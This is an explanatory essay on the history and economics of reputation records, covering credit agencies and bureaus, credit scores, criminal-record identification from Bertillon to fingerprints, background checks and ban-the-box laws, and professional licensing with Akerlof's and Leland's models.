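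The agency had 133 subscribers by that August. Bunk's *Rate the Room* quotes an early advertisement inviting merchants to test the service for free. They could bring a list of their recent bad debts and see what the agency had on record about each debtor when the goods were sold. This test could show that the agency had spotted bad debtors, but a lender also needs to know how many reliable people it had marked as risky.

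Most of the agency's correspondents were local lawyers, including Abraham Lincoln. They sent in reports without pay, and in return the agency promised them work collecting debts for eastern creditors. This kept costs down, but it also meant correspondents earned money when local debts went bad. The agency had about 300 correspondents in 1844 and more than 10,000 by the early 1870s.

The credit agency's correspondents reported on "character, capacity and capital", meaning personal conduct, business ability and property. One warned that an otherwise honest man spent too much time singing. In an 1855 entry, another called Robert L. Brown, a Virginia planter, "a g[oo]d fellow, poor manager, fast liver, slow pay", but still judged him very good for his debts. Brown soon went bankrupt owing $50,000. The agency kept recording his life, including his move to Lynchburg, where his wife taught at a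 school.

Clerks copied the reports into large ledgers. A subscriber who wanted to know about a shopkeeper went to the office, where a clerk read the entry aloud from behind a raised desk so that the subscriber could take notes but not see the page. The Papers of Abraham Lincoln's *Mercantile Agency* reports that the agency had offices in eighteen cities by 1861. The agency, later known as R.G. Dun & Company, left 2,522 volumes of handwritten reports, according to Harvard Library's *R.G. Dun & Company Credit Reports*.

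The agency boasted that it "made men take their real character along with them". A man who drank heavily at home could no longer pass for sober in New York. The agency was in effect selling village gossip to people a thousand miles away. A villager might hear what the neighbours were saying and answer them, but a shopkeeper in Alabama usually did not know what was in the ledger.

### From prose to ratings

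In 1857 Bradstreet, a rival agency, published a book that replaced prose reports with coded ratings. Subscribers no longer had to visit an office, and hundreds left the Mercantile Agency. The Mercantile Agency objected that nobody could judge a rating without knowing the facts behind it, but in 1859 it published a 519-page book of its own.

The agency's first ratings used a single scale. In 1864 it split the scale into "pecuniary strength" and "general credit", because an honest person might have little money and a rich one might be slow to pay. By 1890 its ratings book had 1.18 million entries, almost ten times as many as in 1864.

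The ratings hid disagreements between correspondents, and clerks converted prose into codes inconsistently. Weinberg describes a study by the sociologists Bruce Carruthers and Barry Cohen of 247 shops selling cloth and similar goods in Chicago in 1877. Neither rating significantly predicted which shops would fail over the next seven years, though only 16 failed, so the study could easily have missed a modest relationship. Even in this small sample, two facts in the written reports did predict failure: being slow to pay and having refused to give the agency a financial statement.

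Merchants would not share their customers' payment histories with Tappan or with each other, so the agency had little systematic information about payments and collected opinions about character instead. Some of the most useful evidence stayed in its subscribers' account books.

### Errors, prejudice and libel

In 1848 the agency reported that the wife of John Beardsley, a shopkeeper in Norwalk, Ohio, was about to file for divorce, that he had transferred his property to others, and that his store would probably close if this was true. His wife had moved out, but she had not filed for divorce. Beardsley complained, the agency refused to change the entry, and he sued.

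Under the libel law of the time, someone who spread a damaging falsehood was liable even for an honest mistake, unless the communication was privileged. A merchant who answered another merchant's confidential question about a customer was protected. The judge in Beardsley's case would have extended this protection to Tappan speaking in person to an interested merchant, but not to clerks reading from ledgers. In 1851 the jury awarded Beardsley $10,000. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial in 1870 because of a mistake over evidence, and Beardsley gave up the case after 22 years.

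By then New York's highest court had taken a more practical view. It protected credit agencies that made honest mistakes, but in 1871 it ruled that this protection applied only when they reported to someone with an immediate financial interest. Bradstreet had no protection because it had sent a false statement to about 10,000 subscribers, few of whom had any dealings with the firm concerned. Most courts followed this rule for the next 25 years.

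The rule limited how far a false report could lawfully spread, but it also gave agencies a reason to keep reports secret, and people can't challenge a report they have never seen. In 1887, a New Jersey judge who wanted stronger protection for the agencies admitted that confidentiality had saved them from a disastrous number of lawsuits.

An agency could also tamper with its own records. In 1854 the Mercantile Agency wrongly reported that Horace Billings, a wealthy tannery owner, was close to failure. Before the trial, the agency destroyed the only copy of the report in its books and replaced it with a harmless one.

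Some reports reflected the correspondent's prejudices more than the merchant's debts. One correspondent found it suspicious that a man spelled his name "Smythe", and another noted an Ohio druggist's friendship with a married woman. Historian Rowena Olegario's *A Culture of Credit* (2006) describes how credit reporters singled out Jewish merchants, whom they often distrusted and found hard to get information about. A merchant denied credit because of such a report was more likely to fail, which could then make the report look accurate.

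### Consumer files and the Fair Credit Reporting Act

Credit reporting began with businesses and only later covered consumers, as History News Network's *Where Did Credit Reporting Come From, and Why is it So Powerful* explains. Josh Lauer's *Creditworthy* (2017) traces this change. The Retail Credit Company, one of the new consumer bureaus, was founded in Atlanta in 1899 and is now called Equifax. By the 1960s, bureaus were also reporting marriages, promotions and arrests.

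The US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 let people find out what a credit bureau held on them and dispute it. The bureau then had to investigate and delete anything that was wrong or that it could not verify. A lender that turned someone down because of a report had to say so and name the bureau. Bureaus also had to leave most negative information out of their reports after seven years.

The Act also restricted access to reports, so that lenders, insurers and employers could get one but a curious neighbour could not. Ullman points out in *Liability of Credit Bureaus after the Fair Credit Reporting Act* that the Act's definitions were partly circular, because they defined a reporting agency by the reports it made and a report by the agency that made it.

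In return, bureaus gained protection from most libel suits over what they disclosed under the Act, unless they acted with malice or intent to injure. Under this law, Beardsley could have seen and corrected his entry more easily, but he would have found it harder to win damages for libel. After the Act, bureaus stopped reporting marriages, promotions and arrests and concentrated on debts and payments, which they could check.

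A right to correct errors does not prevent them. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission published a study in which 1,001 people checked their reports from the three national bureaus. About a quarter found at least one error that might matter to a lender. About 5 percent of the participants moved into a better risk category after corrections raised their credit scores.

Some errors come from confusing one person with another. In 2011 TransUnion, another of the three bureaus, marked thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. It had compared only first and last names. One of the people it marked, Sergio Ramirez, found out when a dealer refused to sell him a car.

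### Why lenders share what they know

Modern bureaus have the payment records that Tappan could not get. Weinberg reports that Equifax, Experian and TransUnion together collect 4.5 billion pieces of information about consumers every month. Lenders supply this information largely because they want to see what other lenders know, as US law does not require them to supply it.

Suppose 1,000 strangers apply to a lender each year and 100 of them would default, at a cost of $500 each. If the lender joins a credit bureau, it can use other lenders' records to spot 60 of those 100 and save $30,000. But rivals can then see from its own records which of its customers are reliable, and it loses $10,000 in profit when they lure some of them away. Joining still leaves the lender $20,000 better off.

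The lender would do even better if it could read everyone else's records and keep its own secret, saving the full $30,000. If every lender did this, there would be no shared records to read. A bureau can prevent this by giving full access only to lenders that contribute.

Sharing is less attractive to a lender that already knows most of its applicants. The lender in the example would not share if it expected to lose $40,000 to rivals. Marco Pagano and Tullio Jappelli reach a similar conclusion with a formal model in *Information Sharing in Credit Markets* (1993). They find that lenders have more reason to share when borrowers move often, and less when lenders fear new competitors.

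The people in the files have no say in this exchange. They are not the bureau's customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere if it is careless. In 2017 Equifax revealed that hackers had copied personal information on up to 143 million people, most of whom had never chosen to deal with the company.

### What shared records do to repayment

In *Credit Reporting, Relationship Banking, and Loan Repayment*, Martin Brown and Christian Zehnder (2007) tested the effect of shared records in a laboratory. Volunteers played lenders and borrowers for real money, and nobody could force a borrower to repay. In some sessions but not others, lenders could see how borrowers had treated other lenders. The experiment also varied whether a lender and a borrower could recognise each other and deal again.

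When borrowers and lenders could deal only once and lenders could not see past repayments, the credit market almost collapsed. Shared records made a large difference in this case, because a borrower who defaulted on one lender would struggle to get a loan from the next. When repeat lending was possible, shared records had almost no effect on repayment, because borrowers already wanted to keep their lender, as the two-partner model predicts. But the records made it harder for lenders to profit from being the only ones who knew a borrower was reliable.

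*The Supply- and Demand-Side Impacts of Credit Market Information*, by Alain de Janvry, Craig McIntosh and Elisabeth Sadoulet (2010), separated the effects of what lenders knew from the effects of what borrowers knew. It studied a lender to small businesses in Guatemala whose branches began using a new credit bureau at different times. Borrowers did not know about the bureau at first, so it could help the lender choose among them but could not yet pressure them to repay. The researchers then taught a randomly chosen set of borrowers how the bureau worked.

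The lender gained a lot from better selection alone, and gained more once borrowers understood the system. Good borrowers did better and weaker ones did worse. The study also shows why secrecy was a poor policy for the Mercantile Agency if it wanted to make people more honest. A hidden record can be used to screen people, but it can deter only those who know or suspect that it exists.

In 2012 Chile required its credit bureaus to stop reporting past defaults for 2.8 million people, about a fifth of all adults. Liberman, Neilson, Opazo and colleagues (2018), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, used earlier data to work out who would look safer to lenders after the deletion and who would look riskier. People who looked safer borrowed 11.8 percent more. Those who looked riskier borrowed 6.4 percent less, because lenders could no longer tell people who had defaulted from similar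 people who had not. Total borrowing fell by 3.5 percent.

Poorer people with short credit histories and no defaults were among those hurt most, because their clean record had been one of the few things in their favour. The study measures borrowing rather than honesty, so it does not show whether a fresh start made former defaulters more careful.

A record of defaults alone, much like the medieval model's record of unpaid judgments, can make borrowers more careful than a fuller record would. In *Sharing Default Information as a Borrower Discipline Device*, Jorge Padilla and Marco Pagano (2000) model lenders who can share either defaults alone or everything they know. If lenders can see that a borrower is fundamentally sound, one default hurts the borrower less, so the borrower has less reason to avoid it.

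### What a score leaves out

Today's credit scores are statistical forecasts. Fair, Isaac, founded in 1956, sold lenders formulas based on how past borrowers had behaved, and in 1989 it introduced the FICO score, a general score calculated from bureau files. It usually runs from 300 to 850. The company says payment history makes up about 35 percent of the score and the amount owed about 30 percent. The rest depends on how long the person has had credit, how much of it is new, and what kinds they use.

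Unlike Tappan's clerks, the formula gives identical files the same score, and it doesn't count a person's singing against them. But it also leaves out facts that a careful lender might want to know, such as income and savings. Someone who missed three payments while in hospital gets the same score as someone who didn't bother to pay, if their files are otherwise the same. A person who has always paid cash may have no score at all, however reliable they are.

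A credit score is also a forecast of whether someone will repay debts, which is a narrower question than whether they are honest. Newton cheated people on weight, but he could have had an excellent score because a credit file would have recorded only whether he paid his bills.

People adjust their behavior to what the formula measures. Someone who uses a credit card heavily and clears it every month can often raise their score by paying a few days earlier, before the card company reports the balance, even though their spending and ability to pay haven't changed. Others keep old cards they never use, or build up a payment history by taking out a small loan they don't need.

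In a 2016 experiment that Kadens describes, players could see a score based on how often each of their neighbours had cooperated over the last five rounds, but anyone could secretly pay to raise their own. Many of those who did so bought only a point or less per round. They cooperated less than honest players, looked about as trustworthy, and earned more even after paying for the points. Overall cooperation did not fall despite the cheating.

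American borrowers found a similar way to acquire a good record. A cardholder can add someone else to an account as an "authorised user", and the account's history may then appear in that person's credit file. Parents and spouses had long done this for their families. By the mid-2000s, companies were paying people with good records to add strangers, who bought a history of punctual payments they had never made. In 2007 Fair, Isaac announced that it would leave authorised-user accounts out of its next formula. That would also have lowered the scores of many spouses and children who really did share the account, so the company reversed its decision and tried to design a formula that distinguished relatives from paying strangers.

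## Criminal records and the problem of false names, 1800s to today

In a nineteenth-century city, criminals could escape their records by giving a new name. Villagers would have recognised a local thief, but a Paris magistrate knew only the name, age and birthplace the thief gave. If the court found no convictions under that name, it sentenced the thief as a first offender. Ellenbogen and Langmead point out that repeat offenders faced heavier sentences, which gave them a strong reason to lie, and that the state had no reliable way to contradict them.

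Farcy quotes a prosecutor's figures for 1880, when Paris had nearly a sixth of France's known repeat offenders. Repeat offenders made up more than half of the people the city's criminal court convicted. The true share was probably higher, since nobody could count those who had hidden their records behind false names.

### Brands, cards and registers

France branded some convicts with a hot iron until 1832. A brand marked a person as a convict whatever name they used, but nobody could correct it after a wrongful conviction. Kaluszynski (2011), in *Alphonse Bertillon et l'anthropométrie judiciaire*, writes that once branding ended, the police had no equally effective way to recognise an offender.

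French courts at first sent two ministries lists of everyone they had sentenced to prison, and the ministries kept central registers. Tailhades (1979), in *Rapport sur le projet de loi relatif à l'automatisation du casier judiciaire*, a report to the French Senate, explains that these documents piled up until they were very hard to search. In 1850 the justice ministry replaced them with the *casier judiciaire*, a system in which the court at each convict's birthplace kept a card on them. A judge in Lyon who wanted to know about a man born in Rouen only had to write to Rouen. The ministry itself kept the cards of people born abroad.

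The birthplace was a good choice because it stays the same when a person moves. But the judge relied mainly on the accused for both the birthplace and the name.

Britain set up a national register under the Habitual Criminals Act of 1869, which also required prisons to photograph convicts. An Act of 1871 put the register for England under the head of the London police. According to Digital Panopticon, a research project on criminal records, people already considered the register a failure by 1874. The police kept compiling registers, and The National Archives estimates that the volumes it has offered for digitisation name about 203,000 people. The entries include height, complexion and aliases, though a list of aliases is little help if the offender invents a new one.

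The Paris police had a similar problem with photographs. They had 60,000, mostly filed in alphabetical order, so an officer needed the prisoner's real name to find the right one. At one second per photograph, comparing one prisoner with all of them would have taken almost 17 hours.

### Filing people by their measurements

Alphonse Bertillon, a clerk at the Paris police headquarters, proposed filing people by the size of their bones, which hardly changes after about the age of twenty. The head of the Paris police rejected the idea in 1879. His successor, Ernest Camescasse, gave Bertillon two assistants and three months to identify one repeat offender. *L'anthropométrie au service de l'identification des récidivistes* (Sanchez, 2011) dates the first success to 20 February 1883. By the end of 1884 the police had measured 19,771 people and identified 290.

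Camescasse had a particular reason to be interested, since he had helped draft a proposal to exile certain repeat offenders to a colony for life. The proposal became law in 1885. The law required proof of earlier convictions, and it gave anyone who had several a much stronger reason to use a false name.

Francis Galton, an English scientist, visited Bertillon's office and described it in *Finger Prints* (1892). Clerks first looked up each prisoner in an alphabetical catalogue, since many gave their real names. They measured the rest, taking seven or eight minutes for each prisoner. They sorted the cards by four measurements: the length and breadth of the head, the length of the middle finger and the length of the foot. They classed each measurement as small, medium or large, which gave 81 (3⁴) main groups. Further measurements and eye colour divided these into smaller groups. This let a clerk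 find a card without knowing the prisoner's name.

As Galton understood the official figures, the system caught 562 prisoners who gave false names in 1890 and missed at least four others, whom the police recognised in some other way. Nobody knew how many more had fooled both the system and the police, so the figures don't establish how accurate the system was.

The case of Philippe Sauthier shows how the method worked. In 1905 a court sentenced him to eight years in prison followed by exile. He said he was Charles Félix, a German with only three convictions, too few for exile. The police compared the cards under both names and found they described the same man. Sanchez notes that his real name remained uncertain for lack of formal proof, but this hardly mattered because the convictions were his under either name.

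The files were much less useful when officials had never measured the person. In 1903 the police in British Guiana arrested three men they suspected of escaping from the penal colony in French Guiana. One gave his name as "Pincon". The French measurement office found no match for any of them. An official then showed their photographs to other prisoners, who recognised "Pincon" as François Pinson. He had missed about six annual roll calls, yet nobody had reported his escape.

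### One in four million

A match between two sets of measurements might be a coincidence. Traces de France's *Alphonse Bertillon* describes the reasoning behind his confidence that this was unlikely. If two people have a one-in-four chance of agreeing on height, and the same chance of agreeing on a second measurement, they have a one-in-sixteen chance of agreeing on both. For eleven measurements, the chance is

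(1/4)¹¹ = 1/4,194,304.

The chance that one stranger's card will match is 1 in 4,194,304. If the police search a million cards for someone who is not in the files, the expected number of chance matches is 1,000,000/4,194,304, or about 0.24. Roughly one search in five would turn up at least one wrong person. An office that made 60 such searches a day would find about 14 chance matches daily.

The calculation also assumes that the measurements are independent, and Galton objected that they are not. A tall man usually has long arms and large feet, so someone who matches him on height will probably match him on other measurements too. If, because of this overlap, eleven measurements distinguish people only as well as eight independent ones, the chance that two different people match is 1 in 65,536, and a search of a million cards would find about 15 wrong people.

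Galton tested how well five body measurements could tell people apart, using 500 people from his own laboratory. He sorted each measurement into three classes, which gave 243 possible combinations. Of these, 83 were empty and one contained 24 people, whereas an even spread would have put about two people in each. His counts imply that two people picked at random from the 500 had about a 1 in 93 chance of sharing a combination, compared with 1 in 243 if the measurements had been independent and the classes equal in size.

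He still thought the method was useful. He could tell apart even the 24 people in the largest group by their exact measurements, height and eye colour. He estimated that twelve careful measurements would distinguish at least 2,000 adults of the same sex, and perhaps many more. Paris already had 60,000 sets of measurements by the end of 1887.

More measurements reduce chance matches but give the police more opportunities to make a mistake. The National Library of Medicine notes that even well-trained officers sometimes got different results for the same person. If each of eleven measurements had a 5 percent chance of landing in the wrong class, about 43 percent of returning offenders would have at least one in the wrong class, and a clerk who looked only under the exact combination of classes would miss them.

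Kaluszynski explains that measurements could show that two sets of records belonged to different people, but could not prove that they belonged to the same person, since identical twins might match. Bertillon therefore added standard photographs and detailed notes on scars, moles and tattoos. Police used the measurements to narrow the search, and the photographs and notes to help settle whether they had the right person.

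### Fingerprints

Fingerprints were better proof of identity. William Herschel, a British official in India, had collected them since the 1850s. In an 1888 lecture, Galton showed prints that Herschel had taken from his own fingers 28 years apart. Galton also compared seventeen pairs of twins. The general patterns of their prints were often alike, but the small details of the ridges differed, so he saw no danger of mistaking one twin for the other.

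Galton distinguished two questions a record-keeper might ask. The first is whether someone is the same person as the one on record, as when a pensioner comes to collect a payment, and the clerk only has to compare two fingerprints to answer it. The second is who an unknown person is, and whether they are in the files at all, which requires a way to search thousands of cards.

Juan Vucetich, a police official in Argentina, began filing prisoners' fingerprints under his own system in 1891. In British India, the police chief Edward Henry introduced another system, which he developed with his assistants Azizul Haque and Hem Chandra Bose. Clerks first noted which of a person's ten fingers had a whorl, a roughly circular pattern. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations, so a million cards spread evenly among them would form groups of fewer than a thousand, which clerks could divide further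 by other features.

Fingerprints are not spread evenly across the groups, because someone with a whorl on one finger is more likely to have whorls on others. This made some groups slow to search, but it did much less harm than correlation did to Bertillon's calculation. The groups only had to lead a clerk to a manageable number of cards, because the proof of identity came from comparing the ridges.

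Scotland Yard adopted Henry's fingerprint system in 1901. According to an article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, an English court in 1902 accepted a fingerprint as evidence that a burglar had been at the scene, and by 1904 Scotland Yard was handling as many as 300 fingerprint cards a week.

France moved the *casier judiciaire*, its national file of convictions, to a single computerised service in Nantes under a 1980 law, but it still files convictions by name, sex, and date and place of birth rather than by fingerprint. The Ministère de la Justice's *Circulaire du 14 février 2014 relative à l'amélioration du processus d'enregistrement* (2014) reports that staff had to examine nearly 12,500 entries closely in 2012, about 1 percent of the decisions the service received, because of complications such as aliases and stolen identities. Courts can ask for a fingerprint comparison,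 but the service's staff are not authorised to use the fingerprint reports. If it remains unclear who committed an offence, the conviction stays out of the file.

A false name can cause two errors. If an offender invents one, their record is split in two, and each part looks less serious than the full record would. If the offender uses a real person's name, an innocent person acquires a conviction. Both errors occur because the record follows a name, so a criminal record is only as reliable as its link to one person's body. Online sellers can avoid such a link by opening new accounts, and AI systems cannot provide one because they have no bodies.

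### When employers see the record

French law limits who can read the file. In 1979, only courts and prosecutors could see the whole record. Some public bodies received a shorter version. A third version listed only the most serious convictions, and only the person concerned could request it. In the United States, private companies sell criminal background checks to employers and landlords.

In 2001, the sociologist Devah Pager ran an experiment in Milwaukee to test how employers respond to a criminal record. She published the results in 2003 in *The mark of a criminal record*. Pager sent four male college students, a black pair and a white pair, to apply for entry-level jobs. The students in each pair applied to the same employers with nearly identical qualifications, except that one reported a conviction for possessing cocaine with intent to sell. They switched roles each week so that any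 difference in their manner would not distort the result. The white pair applied to 150 employers and the black pair to 200.

Employers called back 34 percent of the white applicants without a record and 17 percent of those with one. For black applicants, the figures were 14 percent and 5 percent. A record halved a white applicant's chances of a callback and cut a black applicant's by almost two-thirds. White applicants with a record did at least as well as black applicants without one.

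The comparison between applicants with and without a record is strong because both groups applied to the same employers. The evidence that a record harms black applicants more than white applicants is weaker, since that difference was not statistically significant in the full sample. *Sequencing Disadvantage* (Pager, 2009) describes a larger experiment in New York that supports that finding.

Only four of the 350 Milwaukee employers checked references, so most of those who turned applicants away after seeing a conviction didn't try to find out whether the person had changed. In the medieval model of a court without force, a trader who paid a judgment returned to good standing. Pager's applicants had supposedly served their sentences, but employers still held the convictions against them. Fear of such treatment may deter a first offence, but someone who already has a record and can't find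 honest work has less to lose from a second.

### Hiding the question

Many American states and cities have responded with "ban the box" laws, named after the box that applicants tick on application forms if they have a conviction. These laws stop employers from asking about convictions at the start of hiring, though they can usually ask later. Agan and Starr's *The Effect of Criminal Records on Access to Employment* supports the laws' premise that a record keeps many applicants from getting far enough to show what they can do.

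But an employer who can't see criminal records may guess who has one from the group an applicant belongs to. Suppose an employer values a worker without a record at 1 and a worker with a record at −3. In one group of applicants, 10 percent have a record, and in another, 30 percent do. If the employer can ask about records, it considers everyone without one in both groups. If it can't, an average applicant from the first group is worth 0.9 − 0.3, or 0.6, and one from the second is worth 0.7 − 0.9, or −0.2. An employer willing to discriminate would reject the whole second group, including the 70 percent who have no record.

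Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, tested whether this happens. They sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men, with race and criminal history assigned at random, to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after such laws took effect. According to the University of Michigan Institute for Social Research, employers that asked about records called white applicants slightly more often than otherwise identical black applicants. After the laws took effect, the gap more than quadrupled.

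Similarly, when credit bureaus in Chile deleted records of past defaults, lenders became more cautious about people who had never defaulted. In both cases, hiding bad records made good records less useful to the people who had them.

Studies of employment itself disagree. According to the Washington Examiner, Shoag and Veuger concluded that the laws help low-skilled black workers, while Jennifer Doleac found that black and Hispanic men without college degrees became less likely to have a job. Agan and Starr's experiment is better evidence of how employers treat otherwise identical applicants, but it measured callbacks, so it doesn't show how many people found work.

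### Errors in American background checks

These laws usually delay a background check rather than prevent one, so applicants still depend on its accuracy. Sarah Lageson and Robert Stewart compared official state reports for 101 people in New Jersey with two kinds of private check, one from a federally regulated company and one from an unregulated website. According to ACSOL's *The problem with criminal records* (2024), a campaign group's copy of the study's abstract, the regulated checks wrongly attributed at least one item to 60 percent of participants, and the unregulated checks to 50 percent. The University of Maryland, where Stewart works, reports that the checks also missed at least one real charge for about 90 percent of participants.

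A sample of 101 people from one state can't establish the national error rate. It also doesn't show how often checks report a record for someone who has none. But even if the national rates were half as high, an employer could not safely assume that a check was correct, or that a person with a clean report had no record.

In a statement quoted by HR Dive, a news site for personnel managers, Stewart blames the errors partly on matching people by name and date of birth instead of fingerprints. Suppose 20,000 people share a common name and their births are spread evenly over 50 years, or about 18,000 days. Each of them then shares a birth date with about one other person in the group on average. For people with that name, name and date of birth are less reliable identification than Bertillon's eleven measurements would have been in a file of a million people, if his assumptions had been right.

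Better matching would not fix every error. The Appeal, a news site about criminal justice, reports that many background checks don't show whether an arrest led to a conviction. Some states seal or expunge old records, but background-check companies sometimes keep reporting them.

In *Study shows background checks don't always check out* (2024), Stewart suggests that states or the FBI could carry out the checks, perhaps using fingerprints or other biometric data, although this might take longer. This should reduce mistaken identity. It is less clear how much it would improve the rest of the record, because the New Jersey study measured accuracy against the state's reports and so could not test those reports for errors.

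## Professional licensing, 1850s to today

A professional licence begins with a test, so a medical board can turn away a hopeless candidate who has never treated anyone. A criminal record begins with an offence and a credit file with a loan, so someone has to take a risk on a person before others can use either record as a warning. A medical board can also withdraw a licence later, and the doctor then can't legally work even for patients who still trust them.

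A licence usually also limits what the holder may do. In the early twentieth century, California licensed midwives but prohibited them from using forceps or giving drugs, as Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) describe in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*.

Because the board investigates doctors, patients only have to ask whether a doctor has a licence, much as merchants in the medieval model only asked about unpaid judgments. A cheat in that model could get a clean record by taking a new name, but a doctor who did the same after losing a licence would have to qualify again or forge the papers.

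### From guilds to the medical register

Craft guilds typically admitted a new master only after years of apprenticeship. Existing masters judged the newcomers they would soon compete with, so they had a reason to keep numbers down. Some medieval rulers also tested doctors. The Regulatory Transparency Project's *Occupational Licensing Run Wild* mentions simple forms of medical licensing in Germany, Naples, Sicily and Spain in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries.

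The modern system in Britain dates from the *Medical Act 1858*, which followed what the Health Foundation calls a lengthy campaign to abolish quackery. The Act's stated purpose was to help patients "distinguish qualified from unqualified Practitioners". Patients could not easily do this from diplomas alone, because the Act recognised eleven classes of qualification from colleges, universities and apothecaries' societies across the United Kingdom.

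The Act created a council, now called the General Medical Council, whose registrar had to print and sell an alphabetical list of doctors every year. Courts presumed that anyone missing from the list was not registered. Local officials had to report the death of any doctor, which made it harder for an impostor to practise under a dead doctor's name. The registrar could also write to ask doctors whether they still practised, and remove those who did not answer within six months.

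The register gave each doctor's address and qualifications but nothing about their conduct. The council could remove a doctor for a crime or for "infamous Conduct in any professional Respect", but a doctor could also be removed for failing to answer a letter. The next edition left out the name in either case, so readers could not tell why it had gone.

Under the Act, unregistered people could still treat patients and accept payment, but they could not sue for their fees, hold medical posts in the armed forces or public hospitals, or sign valid medical certificates. Anyone who falsely claimed to be registered faced a fine of up to £20.

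### Dr Dent's reputation

American states went further. In 1877 Illinois began requiring a licence to practise medicine. A year later, according to Anderson and colleagues, the state's board of health estimated that the law had driven at least 1,400 practitioners without degrees out of Illinois.

West Virginia passed a similar law in 1882. It gave doctors three ways to qualify: a degree from a "reputable" medical college, ten years of continuous practice in the state before March 1881, or an examination. Anyone who practised without a certificate faced a fine of $50 to $500, up to a year in jail, or both.

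A doctor named Dent had practised in Newburg since 1876, several years short of the ten that would have qualified him by experience. He had a diploma from the American Medical Eclectic College of Cincinnati, but the state board decided that the college was not reputable. He kept practising, and a court fined him $50. His lawyer argued that a doctor's established reputation was his property, just as his land was, and that the state had taken it without due process of law.

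In 1889 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld West Virginia's medical licensing law in *Dent v. West Virginia*. The Court accepted that the right to continue in a profession could be very valuable, but ruled that states could require appropriate qualifications that people could obtain through reasonable study. It reasoned that almost everyone may need a doctor but few people can judge a doctor's learning and skill, so most have to rely on a licence from somebody who can.

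Dent's patients had been judging him for years, and both sides agreed that his practice was lucrative. The Court's argument implies that the patients' judgment was weak evidence of his skill. A patient may recover without knowing whether the treatment helped, and people choosing a doctor can't hear from the patients who died.

### How bad goods drive out good ones

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain what can happen to a market when buyers can't judge what they are buying. His reasoning also applies to doctors.

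The quality of the cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Each car is worth its quality to its owner and 1.5 times its quality to a buyer, so every car should be sold. Owners know how good their own cars are, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale.

At a price of 1, owners will sell only the cars with a quality of 1 or less. Their average quality is 0.5, which makes an average car worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1. If the price falls to 0.75, the owners of the better cars withdraw them. The average drops to 0.375, and an average car is now worth only about 0.56. At any price p up to 2, the average quality is p/2, and a car is worth

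1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p

to a buyer, which is always less than the price. At prices above 2, owners offer every car, but an average one is still worth only 1.5. No price works, so nobody trades. If buyers could see the quality of each car, trade would create an average gain of 0.5 per car.

The market collapses completely partly because of the numbers Akerlof chose. If a car were worth more than twice its quality to buyers, they would pay a price high enough to bring out every car. Sick people may value even mediocre treatment very highly, so patients' ignorance would not necessarily destroy the market for doctors. But Akerlof's example shows why honest sellers might want someone to vouch for them. He lists guarantees, brand names and chains as possible solutions, along with the licensing of doctors, lawyers and barbers.

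### Leland's minimum standard

In 1979 Hayne Leland showed that quality tends to fall in markets like this, and that a minimum standard can make people better off in some of them. Akerlof's numbers can illustrate this.

If the law bans the sale of any car with a quality below m, then at a price of p the cars on sale range in quality from m to p. Their average quality is (m + p)/2, so a car is worth 0.75(m + p) to a buyer, which is at least p as long as p is no more than 3m. The owners of the best cars want a price of 2, so a minimum quality of 2/3 is just high enough to bring every car above it back onto the market.

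The ban keeps the worst third of the cars off the market, but trade in the rest creates a gain of about 0.44 per car, counting the banned ones. That is almost 90 percent of the gain possible with perfect information.

A standard of 1.5 would also keep the market open, but it would ban three-quarters of the cars and cut the total gain to about 0.22. The remaining sellers would still prefer it, because if buyers compete until the price equals what an average car is worth to them, the average seller's profit is about 0.88, up from about 0.67 under the lower standard. Leland warns that a profession allowed to set its own standard will probably set it too high.

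The case for a standard also depends on suppliers' costs. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger agrees that buyers' ignorance can cause quality to decline, but finds that this does not by itself justify licensing.

### Friedman's reply

Milton Friedman had already attacked licensing more broadly in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), arguing that members of a profession usually demand it and their customers seldom do. A plumber gains a lot from having fewer competitors, while each customer loses a little and has many other concerns. The people who know enough to run a licensing board also usually belong to the profession. Friedman believed that the American Medical Association had kept down the number of doctors by influencing which medical schools the states would accept.

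The make-up of Britain's council shows why he worried about this. The medical colleges, apothecaries' societies and universities chose 17 of its members, and the Crown chose six. The Act did include one safeguard against professional rivalry. Nobody could lose their place on the register for adopting an unorthodox theory of medicine.

Friedman preferred certification, in which the state says who is qualified but lets other people offer the same service. A patient short of money could choose a cheaper, uncertified practitioner. The 1858 Act was closer to certification than to the West Virginia law, since it required a public list of qualified doctors but did not ban everyone else from treating patients.

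Certification provides the same information as a licence and restricts competition less. But it protects only people who check it and can act on what they find. Someone who arrives at a hospital unconscious can do neither. Certification also doesn't protect third parties. Friedman accepted that an incompetent doctor who started an epidemic would harm people who had never hired the doctor, but he thought most treatment concerned only the doctor and the patient.

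### Why American licensing spread

If Friedman was right about motives, states should have adopted licensing mainly where professions wanted to restrict entry. If the demand came from confused customers, licensing should have spread as professional work became harder to judge. Law and Kim (2005), in *Specialization and Regulation*, tested these explanations on eleven occupations in the Progressive Era, the decades around 1900, using the dates of state licensing laws and changes in the number of people entering each occupation. For medicine, they also examined death rates, malpractice and doctors' earnings. They concluded that the evidence fits the second explanation better, at least for that period.

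Law and Kim's evidence that licensing saved lives is weaker. Anderson and colleagues explain that Law and Kim compared state death rates with an index of how strictly each state regulated doctors. Stricter states had fewer maternal deaths, but the data covered only 1920 and 1930, so something else that changed in those states could explain the difference. Law and Kim put more trust in their finding that appendicitis deaths were also lower, because appendicitis occurs more or less at random.

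### Midwives and maternal deaths

Early midwifery offers a better test. At the start of the twentieth century, most American women gave birth at home with one doctor or midwife, so it was fairly clear whose work had affected the outcome. Midwives had also been almost completely unregulated until then. Twenty-two states began requiring them to hold a licence between 1900 and 1940.

Anderson and colleagues compared changes in maternal deaths in these states with changes over the same years in states without such a law. Licensing reduced maternal mortality by 7 to 8 percent. One version of the estimate was about 44 fewer deaths per 100,000 births, compared with an average of 648. Midwives attended about 40 percent of births before the First World War, so if all the benefit went to their patients, those women's risk of dying fell by about 18 percent.

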